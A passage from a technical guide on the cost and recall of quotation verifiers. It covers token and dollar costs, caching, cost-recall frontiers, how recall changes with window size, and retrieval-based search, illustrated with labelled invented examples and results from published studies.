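plus a smaller term for choosing each token from the vocabulary. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), which estimates energy use, allows six operations per parameter for each token instead of two. In the account by Kaplan and colleagues, six is the figure for training, where the model also has to make a backward pass that costs about twice as much as the forward pass. Two papers could therefore differ by a factor of three over the same model reading the same text, and a report should state its multiplier.

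Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, so N should be the number of active parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives 1.6 trillion parameters for the larger model, with 49 billion active for each token. Using the total would make the parameter term about 33 times too large.

The attention term also depends on the model's design. With a context of one million tokens, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model uses 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, even though it has more active parameters. The formula above would overestimate the computation such a model needs for long prompts. The formula is also of little use for commercial models whose providers do not publish their size.

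### Money and caching

For most builders, money is the cost that matters in the end. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, priced the play of language models at ten board games with a formula that works equally well for verifiers:

cost = p_in(I − H) + p_cache·H + p_out·O

Here I is all input tokens, H is the part of the input that the provider had already processed and stored, O is all output tokens including reasoning, and each p is a price per token. Their price list, dated 28 August 2026, has OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol at $4.00 per million uncached input tokens, $0.40 per million cached ones and $20.00 per million output tokens. At those rates, the windows in the invented example cost:

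| Window (sentences on each side) | Input tokens per excerpt | Operations in the 8-billion-parameter model (trillions) | Input price per 1,000 excerpts at the GPT-5.6-Sol rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | 5.6 | $1.40 |
| 2 | 450 | 7.3 | $1.80 |
| 10 | 850 | 13.8 | $3.40 |
| 50 | 2,850 | 47.7 | $11.40 |
| Whole document | 10,300 | 193 | $41.20 |

A thousand tokens of reasoning per excerpt would add $20 to every row. For the ten-sentence window, that is about six times the cost of the reading, so a chart of input tokens alone would omit most of the total cost.

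When several prompts begin with the same text, the provider can process that text once and cache the result for reuse. *From Large to Super-Tiny* (2025) describes a workload in which prompts averaged 1,792 tokens, but with caching the model had to process only 128 new tokens per request.

A verifier can reuse the document text across excerpts if the prompt starts with the document and ends with the claim. Checking the first excerpt against the whole document then costs 4.12 cents, and checking each later one costs 0.52 cents. A window of fifty sentences on each side costs 1.14 cents every time, because each excerpt has a different window with little text to reuse. With six or more excerpts per document, reading the whole document is cheaper on average than reading the windows. Like Zhang, Li and colleagues' price list, these figures exclude any surcharge for storing text or for long prompts.

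A test set that takes many excerpts from each document can therefore make long contexts look cheaper than they would be for someone who checks a single quotation. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels. NovelQA puts all its questions about a novel into one prompt, so the model reads the novel only once. Measured this way, retrieving relevant passages cost half as much as reading the whole novel. When the questions came one at a time, as they would from real users, retrieval cost less than a twentieth as much, with roughly equal accuracy. Caching would narrow the gap today, but only if the provider still has the novel stored when the next question arrives. A verifier's cost should be measured on the mix of excerpts and documents that its users will bring.

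Some costs arise only once. A verifier that searches may need an index of each document, and every verifier needs a calibration run. If the one-off costs come to F and the verifier checks m excerpts, then

cost per excerpt = F/m + average cost of checking one excerpt.

Indexing a 10,000-token document adds 10,000 tokens to the check of a single excerpt, but only 500 tokens per excerpt if twenty excerpts share the index. Because a small model often does the indexing, it is best to add indexing and checking together in dollars or operations and to report their token counts separately.

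A one-off expense can also reduce the running cost. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require information from several Wikipedia pages, Kapoor and colleagues searched for prompts with fewer and shorter examples. The resulting prompts cut the cost per question by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy, and the savings covered the cost of the search after 1,350 questions.

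A model's price can't be inferred from its active parameter count alone. In June 2024, one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B, although both have about the same number of active parameters. Prices also change quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend publishing input and output token counts alongside dollar costs, so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices.

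### Waiting time

The number of operations alone does not predict how long a verifier takes. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains that a model reads the whole prompt in one parallel pass but writes its answer one token at a time, running the full model for each new token. During writing, much of the time is often spent moving data from memory, which leaves the arithmetic units idle. A verifier that reads 850 tokens and writes 1,000 will therefore usually take longer than one that reads 10,300 and writes 20, even though it performs about a sixth of the operations.

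Waiting time also depends on whether the calls can run at the same time. Ten independent runs on the same window can, so they need not take much longer than one. A verifier that decides after each reading whether to widen the window has to make its calls one at a time. Builders should measure waiting time under the load they expect in use, because a large batch of tests can hit the provider's rate limits and cause delays that ordinary users would never see.

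### Comparing verifiers by cost and recall

*AI Agents That Matter* helped establish the practice of comparing systems at equal cost. In 2024, several elaborate agents (systems in which a language model works through a task over many steps) had the best reported results on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Kapoor and colleagues compared them with simply asking the model again, up to five times and with a little more randomness each time, whenever its code failed the example tests. No agent was significantly more accurate, and one cost over 50 times as much.

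The same control is possible for context. Reading the whole document takes as many tokens as reading the ten-sentence window twelve times, so a builder can average the scores from twelve readings of the window, reset the threshold and compare the recall with that of one full reading. If recall is equal, there is no evidence from this comparison that the extra context was necessary. If the full reading catches more, the advantage comes from the additional text and not simply from the extra computation.

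One can compare many verifiers by plotting each one's resource use on the horizontal axis and its recall, the share of misleading excerpts it catches, on the vertical axis. A verifier is on the frontier if no other verifier does at least as well on both measures and better on at least one.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) drew such frontiers for nine models on nine benchmarks, covering coding, science, web browsing and customer service. The most expensive model tested was on the frontier in only one of the nine. The frontiers also differed depending on whether they used tokens or dollars. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier in three of the eight benchmarks it ran on, but on the dollar frontier in only one.

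Newer models show the same mismatch. In the board games of Zhang, Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Luna was on the dollar frontier in all ten games and on the token frontier in three, while Kimi-K2.7-Code was on six token frontiers and no dollar frontier. *TraceBench* (Bendinelli, Dox and Holz, 2026) plots accuracy separately against tokens, money, time and tool calls on a task of finding faults in simulated machines. The most accurate of its four agents cost $1.30 to $1.80 per task, while a less accurate one cost $5.20 to $8.60. Each model ran in different software, which may explain part of the gap. None of these tasks involved checking quotations, so the results don't show which verifier a builder should choose, but they are a good reason to publish both the token and dollar frontiers.

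### Mixing two verifiers

Kapoor and colleagues draw the frontier in both papers as a convex hull, which means that they join the best points with straight lines and drop any point below the lines. The justification is that a user can reach any point on a line by choosing between two systems at random. If a verifier A handles each excerpt with probability p and a verifier B handles the rest, then on average

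cost = p·cost(A) + (1 − p)·cost(B)

recall = p·recall(A) + (1 − p)·recall(B).

Suppose verifier A costs 1 cent per excerpt and catches 40% of the misleading ones, while verifier B costs 5 cents and catches 80%. Tossing a coin to choose between them for each excerpt costs 3 cents on average and catches 60%. The false positive rate also averages, so if A and B both have a rate of 5%, the mixture does too. A third verifier with the same rate, costing 3 cents and catching 55%, is a worse choice than the coin toss, even though neither A nor B beats it on both cost and recall.

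The leaderboard starts its frontier at zero cost and zero accuracy, because not using an agent is always an option. For verifiers compared at a false positive rate of 5%, the frontier starts at zero cost and 5% recall, because flagging 5% of excerpts at random achieves that recall at no cost.

A practical drawback of mixtures is that two people who submit the same quotation may get different checks, and the verifier stays within its budget only on average. Zhang, Li and colleagues instead draw a staircase, which shows the best of the tested systems within each budget. The staircase is more useful to someone who wants a single fixed verifier, while the hull is a stricter test of whether a verifier is worth having.

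Both frontiers depend on the sample. When Zhang, Li and colleagues resampled their matches 5,000 times, one configuration of GPT-5.6-Sol stayed on the dollar frontier in 94% of the samples for the game *Ark Nova* but in only 44% for *Splendor*. The document bootstrap from the previous section can measure how often a verifier stays on a frontier, if each repetition recalculates both cost and recall.

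### What to put in the report

The table below is a template, filled in for the ten-sentence window of the invented example. In this run, six of the 600 excerpts needed a second call because the first answer was malformed.

| Item | Entry for the ten-sentence window (invented) |
|---|---|
| Test set | Version 1: 300 misleading and 300 faithful excerpts |
| False positive rate | Target 5%, measured 15 of 300 |
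| Model | Exact name and version, provider, date of the run |
| Reasoning setting | Off |
| Tokenizer | The model's own, 25 tokens per sentence on average |
| Calls | 606 model calls, no retrieval calls |
| Input tokens | 515,100, none of them cached |
| Output tokens | 12,120, none of them reasoning |
| Input tokens per excerpt | Mean 859, 95th percentile 850, maximum 1,700 |
| Failures and retries | 6 malformed answers, each retried once; no excerpt left without a verdict |
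| Prices and their date | $4.00 input, $0.40 cached input, $20.00 output per million tokens, 28 August 2026 |
| Cost | $2.30 in total, 0.38 cents per excerpt |
| One-off costs | Calibration on 400 excerpts: 340,000 input and 8,000 output tokens, $1.52 |
| Waiting time per excerpt | Median 0.9 seconds, 95th percentile 1.6 seconds, one excerpt at a time |

The mean and upper percentiles of token use matter most for a verifier that adjusts how far it reads for each excerpt. With a fixed window, nearly every excerpt takes the same number of tokens, but an adaptive verifier may use most of its tokens on a few difficult excerpts. A budget based on the typical excerpt would then be far too low.

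The tokenizer belongs in the table because models split text differently. The same window might be 850 tokens for one model and 1,000 for another. A count of words or characters is comparable across models. Providers also define usage differently, as Costa (2026) points out in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, so it helps to keep the raw usage record of every call.

The model's name may not be enough to reproduce a result. While building their leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced the model behind a name without notice, and that services reselling several providers' models could serve versions with different numerical precision. Reporting the date and provider as well at least makes it possible to trace such changes.

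The builder should decide before the test how to count failed calls. Bendinelli and colleagues restarted any task that an outage had interrupted, which is sensible when the aim is to measure ability. Zhang, Li and colleagues counted only the tokens from the final, successful run of each match. In daily use, abandoned attempts also add to the bill, so a verifier's cost should include every token the provider charged for. If an excerpt still has no verdict after the permitted retries, the builder should count it as passed, since nobody would have received a warning.

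## How recall changes as the window grows

Widening the window raises recall only if it brings in text that corrects some of the misleading excerpts and the verifier then uses that text. Coverage, C(w), is the share of misleading excerpts whose correcting text is within w sentences of the excerpt. The use rate, u(w), is the share of covered excerpts that the verifier flags.

Coverage cannot fall as the window grows, since a window of ten sentences contains everything in a window of two. The use rate may fall, because the model may miss a correction in a long text that it would detect in a short one, and because the threshold that holds the false positive rate at 5% may become stricter.

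### Recall from coverage and use

A verifier will also flag some misleading excerpts without having seen the correcting text. If m(w) is the share of uncovered excerpts that it flags, then

recall(w) = C(w)·u(w) + (1 − C(w))·m(w).

This is exact, because it only divides the misleading excerpts into two groups. The working version replaces m(w) with the false positive rate f:

recall(w) ≈ C(w)·u(w) + (1 − C(w))·f

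The assumption is that a model can't tell a misleading excerpt from a faithful one until the window includes the correcting text. If telltale wording or a memorized source reveals that the excerpt is misleading, m will be higher than f. The same happens when the window contains a hint but not the correction. In the street-lamp report, a sentence near the quotation might introduce a comparison with other streets, and a cautious model might flag the excerpt because of it. Scattered corrections have a similar effect. In Ebert's review, a few of the remarks about the activists could raise the score before the window contains all of them.

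If the faithful excerpts have more caveats nearby than the misleading ones, m could also be lower than f. Those caveats cause the false alarms that make up f, and an uncovered misleading excerpt with fewer caveats nearby would cause fewer false alarms.

The distance labels make the assumption easy to check. In the invented test set, a window of ten sentences on each side leaves 105 misleading excerpts uncovered, so at a 5% rate the verifier should flag about five of them. If it flagged 20, m would be 19% and recall would be almost five points higher than the formula predicts. Those extra flags would not be evidence of how much reading the correction helps.

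Some current evaluations deliberately give the judge no window around the quotation. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examines clinical claims accompanied by verbatim quotations from guidelines, and it prompts the judging model to treat the quotation as the only source of support. Such a judge can detect that a claim overstates its quotation, but it can't detect that the guideline withdraws the quoted advice a paragraph later.

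Labelling coverage by hand is slow. *Sufficient Context* (2024) uses an automatic rater to judge whether retrieved text contains enough information to answer a question, with 93% accuracy. A similar rater could label windows as covered or uncovered more quickly, but its mistakes would distort the use rate. Whenever it labelled an uncovered window as covered, the verifier would appear to have failed to use a correction that the window didn't contain.

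A larger window can raise a score by covering more text, without any improvement in a reader's ability to detect misleading quotations. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), for example, counts a sentence in a research summary as supported if any reference within w sentences of it supports it. The score rose for every system tested as w went from 0 to 5, which the paper notes is expected because a larger window contains more references.

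### The curve for the invented example

In the invented test set, suppose the use rate is 0.90 with two sentences on each side, and then falls to 0.88, 0.80 and 0.66 as the window grows. With a false positive rate of 5%, the formula gives:

| Window (sentences on each side) | Coverage | Use rate | Covered excerpts flagged | Uncovered excerpts flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 15 | 5% |
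| 2 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 108 | 9 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 172 | 5 | 59% |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 204 | 2 | 69% |
| Whole document | 1.00 | 0.66 | 198 | 0 | 66% |

Reading the whole document covers 45 more excerpts than the fifty-sentence window but catches fewer misleading quotations. Recall equals f + C·(u − f), so it rises only if C·(u − f) rises. When coverage (C) goes from 0.85 to 1, the use rate (u) must therefore stay above 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.75, or about 0.69, for recall to improve. The use rate for the whole document is 0.66, which is slightly too low.

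The use rate may fall because longer text makes the verifier less accurate, or because the newly covered excerpts are harder to catch. Widening the window from ten to fifty sentences adds 60 covered excerpts, all with distant corrections that may be harder to connect to the claim. If the verifier still catches the 172 excerpts it caught before, it catches only 32 of the 60 new ones. If it catches 80% of the new ones, it must now miss about 16 of the 172.

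The builder can distinguish these cases by tracking the 120 excerpts that have a correction within two sentences and calculating their use rate at every window. Their correcting text is always present, so a fall in their use rate must come from the added text or the stricter threshold. In the last step of the table, the verifier went from flagging 204 covered excerpts with the fifty-sentence window to 198 with the whole document, so it must have missed at least six that it had caught before.

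The stricter threshold can lower the use rate even if the model interprets every correction as accurately as before, so the builder should compare scores across windows separately for misleading and faithful excerpts.

The prompt can also make faithful excerpts look more suspicious. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tested models that decide whether an AI agent's stored conclusions have enough support. When the models had to check four additional points, all true, one model's acceptance of valid conclusions fell from 93.3% to 2.6%, while another's fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%. The paper added checks rather than context, but a prompt that asks the verifier to test the claim against every sentence in the window may have a similar effect.

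With 300 misleading excerpts, the drop in recall from 69% to 66% is too small to rule out chance. Suppose a detector reading the whole document catches 30 excerpts that it missed with the fifty-sentence window, but misses 38 that it caught with that window. The difference is then 2.7 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 5.4 points. This result would support the claim that recall levels off, but not that it falls.

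### Published measurements on related tasks

No published study appears to have plotted recall against window size for accurate quotations that mislead. The closest in subject is *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (2026), which deals with academic papers that misreport the work they cite. Adding the full text of the cited paper improved detection, and selecting the sentences most similar to the paper's abstract worked best. This result comes from a single dataset and compares ways of choosing text, not amounts of it. Selecting by similarity to the abstract could also miss a limitation that the abstract omits.

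Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, built a pipeline to check statements by deep research agents, which are AI systems that search for information over many steps and write a report. The pipeline splits sources into chunks, retrieves the five that best match a claim, and determines whether any of them supports it. The researchers measured its accuracy on a subset of FEVER, a collection of claims to verify against Wikipedia, using chunks of 1 to 20 sentences. Accuracy was lowest with chunks shorter than 5 sentences, fluctuated between about 8 and 11 sentences, and levelled off from 13. It peaked at 94.33% with 15 sentences and then dipped slightly.

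The accuracy curve has the shape the coverage model predicts, but 15 sentences is not a recommended window for quotations. Five chunks of that length can give the pipeline 75 sentences from different places, and changing the chunk length also changes which passages the search finds. The claims didn't come with quotations that made them look true. Zhan and colleagues also combined claims that Wikipedia refutes with claims it has too little information to settle, and they reported accuracy instead of recall at a fixed false positive rate. The dip after 15 sentences may be chance. Another test in the same paper used 659 FEVER claims, and at that sample size an accuracy of 94% has a margin of error of nearly two points.

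*Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger jump in recall. It compared a detector that reads up to 32,000 tokens with one limited to 8,000, using 337 answers about documents that averaged 17,500 tokens. A language model had inserted false statements into half of the answers. Recall was 0.55 for the 32,000-token detector and 0.06 for the 8,000-token detector, which had to cut off part of the document in 95% of cases.

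Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to evidence outside the shorter window, but coverage alone can't explain all of it. Eight thousand tokens is about 46% of the average document. If the relevant passages were spread evenly and the use rate were 0.55 in both cases, the formula would give a recall of at least 25% for the shorter window. The two detectors were also different models, and without their false positive rates we can't tell whether the one with the shorter window was less likely to flag any quotation, misleading or not.

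An older comparison tested the same model with different amounts of context. In *MULTIVERS*, Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2021) trained a 440-million-parameter model to judge scientific claims from whole abstracts, at a time when many systems used only a few selected sentences. An annotator had marked whether the evidence for each of 128 claims made sense in isolation. For the 82 claims with self-contained evidence, the model reached the right verdict on 68 with the full abstract and 45 with only selected sentences. For the 46 whose evidence depended on context, it was right on 28 with the full abstract and 6 with only selected sentences.

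Recall fell far more where the evidence depended on context, which strongly suggests that the surrounding text mattered. But recall also fell for self-contained evidence, so part of the loss must come from poor sentence selection or from a format absent from the model's training data. Without the context, the model usually gave no verdict, whereas a misleading excerpt makes the verifier confident in the wrong one.

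A second model in the comparison, trained only on selected sentences, also recovered 28 of the 46. Wadden and colleagues concluded that it had learned to make decisions from insufficient evidence. A verifier that does this would readily pass misleading excerpts. The experiment can't show what happens in long documents, since most of the abstracts were under 512 tokens.

### Experiments that separate coverage from use

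A builder can measure the use rate separately by giving the verifier only the claim, the quotation and the correcting text. Coverage is then 100% and there is no other text to distract the model, so if it passes a misleading excerpt, it failed to see how the correction affects the claim. Each faithful excerpt also needs an extra sentence, such as a caveat that leaves the claim intact, so that the verifier can't identify the misleading excerpts just by the presence of one.

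Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VELD-QA*, ran this kind of comparison on current models. Their 1,452 test questions concern charts, tables and complex page layouts in real documents. The models answered with no document, with only the pages that human annotators had marked as supporting the answer, or with every page. Some of the accuracy figures were:

| Model | Question only | Supporting pages | All pages |
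|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4% | 81.7% | 79.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9% | 80.2% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.0% | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 13.2% | 73.9% | 53.2% |

Coverage is complete in both of the last two columns, so the loss between them comes from a lower use rate. This loss is small for the strongest models and large for Muse Glimmer. It is probably greater on long documents than these averages suggest, because a third of the full dataset consists of chart questions about a single page, and both settings provide that same page.

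The models also read long documents in batches of pages and then combined their findings, which may explain some of the loss. Even when given only the supporting pages, the best model fell more than 18 points short of perfect accuracy. Much of that gap probably arises because charts and tables are hard to read, a problem that a verifier of plain text would not face.

Next, the builder can keep the correcting text and surround it with padding. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, did this with five open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and three sets of claims. They embedded all the evidence for each claim in text from Wikipedia's article on llamas to make prompts of about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. At each length, they placed the evidence at 11 positions from beginning to end.

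Accuracy generally fell as the prompt grew, but the two Qwen3 models did worst at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000. The position of the evidence made a large difference for some models. On the FEVEROUS claims, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.62 with no evidence and 0.82 with the evidence alone. When the evidence came at the start of a padded prompt, its accuracy was 0.83 or 0.84 at every length. When the evidence was 70% of the way through, its accuracy was 0.83 at 2,000 tokens but 0.64 at 8,000, barely above its score with no evidence. Qwen3-32B was steadier, scoring 0.83 at 16,000 tokens and 0.76 at 4,000 with the evidence in the middle.

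These results measure only the use rate, because the evidence was always in the prompt. Accuracy again combines both kinds of error, so some of the changes may reflect a change in the tendency to call claims false. The claims also had no misleading quotation to make them look true.

Whether newer models lose accuracy in the same way depends on the task. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) asked five models to recall facts from an invented book, and they answered 98% to 100% of the questions correctly at 2,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. But *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that models with good overall accuracy at 32,000 tokens could lose 10 to 30 percentage points at 128,000. Finding a stated fact is easier than recognizing that a comparison on page nine undermines a sentence on page two, so a good score on simple recall is weak evidence that the use rate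 is stable.

Another study, *Memory Depth and Reconstructed Context Width* (2026), found no loss of accuracy with longer context, but it was small. A model answered questions using passages from a stored archive. In the runs where the evidence was guaranteed to be included, accuracy was 69.7% with the evidence alone and 74.2% with the full archive of about 70,000 tokens, a difference that was not statistically significant. The published percentages fit a set of 89 questions, which gives each figure a margin of error of more than nine points, so the study could easily have missed a loss of several points.

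Padding the window with irrelevant text may understate the harm that a quotation's real surroundings do. A model can easily ignore an article about llamas, but the rest of the source is about the same subject as the quotation and may seem to support the claim. *Memory Is a Derivation* found that plausible related statements led models to accept more unsupported conclusions than a matched amount of irrelevant text did.

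A builder can use this difference to see where the losses come from. For the whole-document setting, one version of the prompt would keep the quotation and the correcting text in their original places, with an unrelated article filling every other sentence. Suppose the results for the invented test set, with the threshold reset each time, were:

| Text given with the quotation | Use rate |
|---|---|
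| Correcting text only | 0.93 |
| Correcting text in its original place, with irrelevant padding | 0.84 |
| Whole document | 0.66 |

The verifier misses 34% of the misleading excerpts when it reads the whole document. It still misses 7% when the correction is the only text it has to read, so fixing those misses requires a better model or a clearer prompt. The document's length accounts for another 9 percentage points, and its content for the remaining 18.

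*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that performance on mathematics, question answering and coding fell by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, even though the models could retrieve all the relevant information. Placing the evidence right before the question didn't prevent the loss. As a possible remedy, the paper proposes asking the model to recite the evidence before solving the problem. A verifier could similarly quote the sentences that bear on the claim before judging it, though this would use more output tokens.

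Builders can test the effect of position without editing the source. A block of sixty sentences that includes both the street-lamp quotation and its correction can start just before the quotation, end just after the correction, or have both in the middle. The block's length stays the same, and no sentence looks out of place. The neighbouring text changes, however, so the comparison needs many excerpts to average out those differences.

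Finally, the builder can delete the correcting text and leave everything else in the window. If the verifier still flags the excerpt, something other than the correcting text caused the flag. These flags give an estimate of m for excerpts that the window normally covers. As a control, the builder can instead delete an unrelated sentence of similar length.

*TPBench* (2026) used this design on dialogues in which a later turn updates an earlier value. Deleting the update lowered accuracy by 41.0 points more than deleting a matched irrelevant turn in one dataset, and by 16.4 points more in the other. Many dialogues stated the final answer more than once, and deleting every turn that contained it lowered accuracy from 80% to 2% in the first dataset and from 67% to 7% in the second. A builder who deletes only one of several corrections would likewise underestimate how much the verifier relies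 on them.

### Fixed, one-sided, paragraph and section windows

A fixed number of sentences on each side is the simplest window, but another shape may cover more corrections with the same number of tokens. If the annotators recorded where each correction is, the builder can calculate the coverage of any shape without calling a model, and needs new runs only to measure the use rate.

A one-sided window reaches twice as far in one direction for the same amount of text. Reading twenty sentences past the street-lamp quotation would include the correction in the eleventh, whereas reading ten on each side would not. Across a whole test set, the gain is often smaller than this example suggests. Suppose a fraction *a* of the corrections come after the quotation, distances are the same in both directions, and 65% of corrections are within ten sentences and 72% within twenty. Reading twenty sentences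 forward then covers 0.72*a* of the misleading excerpts, while reading ten on each side covers 0.65. The one-sided window does better only if more than 90% of the corrections come after the quotation.

Chun, Aristombayeva and colleagues (2026), in *TRILOGUE*, compared windows of both kinds on podcast-style dialogues that language models had written from news articles. A small classifier had to label claims as true, false or lacking enough information, without seeing the source article. The scores below are F1 for false claims, averaged over three training runs:

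| Dialogue text given | English | Russian | Kazakh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 72.3 | 58.7 | 58.0 |
| Up to 3 turns before | 77.6 | 63.7 | 62.7 |
| Up to 3 turns before and 3 after | 79.3 | 67.4 | 61.9 |
| Full dialogue | 80.3 | 66.5 | 63.7 |

Later turns helped in English and Russian, perhaps because the second speaker sometimes challenges or corrects a claim. The two-sided window also contained up to twice as much added text, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of later turns from the effect of more text. The Russian peak at three turns on each side is within the variation between training runs.

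In this test, the dialogue was the only context. *BiCon-Gate* (2026) reports the opposite effect in a test where the model already had the evidence. The model's average F1 across the classes fell from 63.6 with no dialogue turns to 61.1 at the next setting. The datasets differ, but the contrast is what one would expect if extra text helps mainly when the model still lacks information it needs.

A paragraph window contains the whole paragraph around the quotation, sometimes with the paragraphs on either side. It works well when a writer qualifies a statement right next to it, and it doesn't start or stop in the middle of an argument. A section window includes more text and usually stays on one topic, but it will still miss a correction in another section. Paragraphs and sections vary in length, so the builder should compare them with fixed-length windows with the same average number of tokens.

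The type of section can matter more than the amount of text. *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* (2025) removed named sections from the context of two models that check individual sentences. Without the section on scanning technique, the larger model fell from 0.841 to 0.823 in AUROC, the probability that it scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Removing the comparison with earlier scans slightly improved that model's results, possibly because those sections often referred to scans the model couldn't see.

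Some systems let the content determine where a window ends. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a fixed window of three sentences on each side and one that expands until the next sentence is not similar enough to the query. The expanding window works well when the relevant sentences are next to each other. But in the street-lamp report, it could stop at the details about the lamp model and trial dates and miss the comparison with the old lamps.

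Any fixed radius can miss headings and definitions, because they can apply to text far away from them. A heading such as "Common myths" changes the meaning of every statement in its section, even the eightieth sentence. As *Decontextualization* points out, key pieces of meaning may not be explicit in a local window. In a medical example from Wadden and colleagues, an abstract's finding of no evidence against using ibuprofen applies to Covid-19, but the sentence stating it doesn't mention the disease.

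Suppose the street-lamp report had defined "burglaries" near the beginning as break-ins at sheds and garages, and a newspaper had used a quotation from 150 sentences later to make a claim about homes. A symmetric window would need 7,850 input tokens to reach the definition. The builder could instead supply the document's title, the headings above the quotation and the definitions of any terms it uses. With ten sentences on each side and 100 tokens for these additions, the prompt would be 950 tokens long.

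These additions raise coverage without widening the window. If they contain the correcting text for 24 of the 45 excerpts whose corrections are more than fifty sentences away, coverage at ten sentences rises from 65% to 73%. If the use rate also stays at 0.88, recall rises from 59% to about 66%. That is the same recall as reading the whole document, with less than a tenth of the input tokens.

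## Letting the verifier search: retrieval depth, number of calls and stopping rules

Even with headings and definitions added, the ten-sentence window misses the correcting text for 81 of the 300 misleading excerpts in the invented test set. A wider window would include it for more of them, but extending the window to 150 sentences each way uses 7,850 input tokens.

A search can skip the text between the excerpt and the correction. Suppose a program splits each document into 100 passages, each four sentences or about 100 tokens long. The verifier reads the claim and the quotation, writes a query, receives the five passages that best match it, and judges the claim again. Its two prompts contain 1,200 tokens in total, however far the correction is from the excerpt. Indexing the document takes additional computation, which is shared among the checks that use the index.

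The drawback is that the verifier sees the correction only if the query ranks it among the top five passages.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) compares searching an action log with reading all of it. Its verifier, Sauron, checks an AI assistant's work against a list of criteria, such as whether the assistant consulted a bank account before reporting a total. The log of the assistant's actions stays outside the prompt, and Sauron uses queries to fetch short stretches of it. When the researchers put the whole log in the prompt instead, F1 on 860 criteria rose only from 0.96 to 0.97, while the cost tripled.

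In a separate test with planted faults, Sauron detected 97% of them with a false alarm rate of 2%, at $0.21 and 30 seconds per case. A simpler judge with the full log in its prompt detected 84% with a false alarm rate of 13%, at $0.26 and 14 seconds. The two systems differ in more than how they read, so Sauron's better detection can't be attributed to search alone. Searching is also easier in this task than it is for misleading quotations. Given a criterion about a bank account, the verifier has something specific to look for, but a correction to a quoted statement can take almost any form.

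Searching did not save money on TRAIL, a benchmark of real errors in agents' logs. Sauron found more errors than two judges that read each log in one or two calls, but with GPT-5.6 Sol it cost $841, compared with $441 and $405 for the judges. Sanayei and colleagues explain that ruling out a type of error can require examining the entire log. Faithful excerpts pose the same difficulty because there is no correction to find, so if 99 excerpts in 100 are faithful, the verifier spends most of its budget on them.

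### Searching for text that disagrees

Searching with the claim itself, the obvious query, will tend to fetch passages that agree with it. None of the studies in this section measured this tendency, but it follows from how search works. Search engines rank passages by shared words or similar meaning, which indicates whether a passage is on the same subject, not whether it undermines the claim. A document often repeats its claims in the summary and the conclusion, and those repetitions match the query closely and can take up most of the five places.

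For the street-lamp excerpt, the query "the new lamps reduced burglary" would probably find the correction, because the correction also mentions burglaries and lamps. The query would be less likely to find a correction such as "Police changed how they record break-ins during the trial, so the figures before and after are not comparable."

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of the same mismatch. To check that the founder of Acme was born in France, a verifier needs three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is in France. The last passage shares only the word "France" with the claim. In tests on Wikipedia, a search by shared words alone lost the complete evidence for 25 of 128 claims that a search by both words and meaning had found.

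A second query can describe what would defeat the claim. For a causal claim, that might be a comparison group or a change in how the outcome was measured. For a general claim, it might be an exception or a definition. The search should also skip passages the verifier has already read.

As with window shapes, the builder can compare queries without running the judge. Suppose retrieving five passages per excerpt with the claim alone finds the correcting text for 150 of the 300 misleading excerpts, and giving two of the five places to the second query raises this to 186. Coverage then rises from 50% to 62%. With a use rate of 0.88 and a false positive rate of 5%, recall rises from about 47% to 56%, and the judge reads no more text.

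The verifier can also follow references from one part of the text to another. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checks the claims in AI-written research reports, where many sentences depend on a source cited earlier. In one example, a sentence attributes "this dramatic increase" to layering different materials, but only the sentence before it names the increase and cites a source. The pipeline uses a language model to identify which earlier sentences each sentence depends on, then checks the claim against the sources cited there. A verifier of excerpts could similarly follow "as defined in section 2" or a footnote under a table. *DEER* checks reports against outside sources, so it doesn't establish how often following such references leads to a correction.

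### Varying one setting at a time

How much a searching verifier reads depends on the number of passages per call, the number of calls, and the rule that ends the search. If a builder changes all of these together, a rise in recall has no clear cause. The comparisons below isolate them, using the prompt sizes of the invented example and the earlier formula for a verifier that sends everything back to the model at each call:

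| Question | Passages per call | Retrieval calls | Tokens read per excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do more passages help? | 5, then 20 | 1 | 1,200, then 2,700 |
| Do more calls help? | 5 | 1, then 4 | 1,200, then 6,750 |
| Do later queries benefit from earlier results? | 20 in one call, or 5 in each of four | 1 or 4 | 2,700 or 6,750 |
| When should the search stop? | 5 | Up to 4 | Up to 6,750 |

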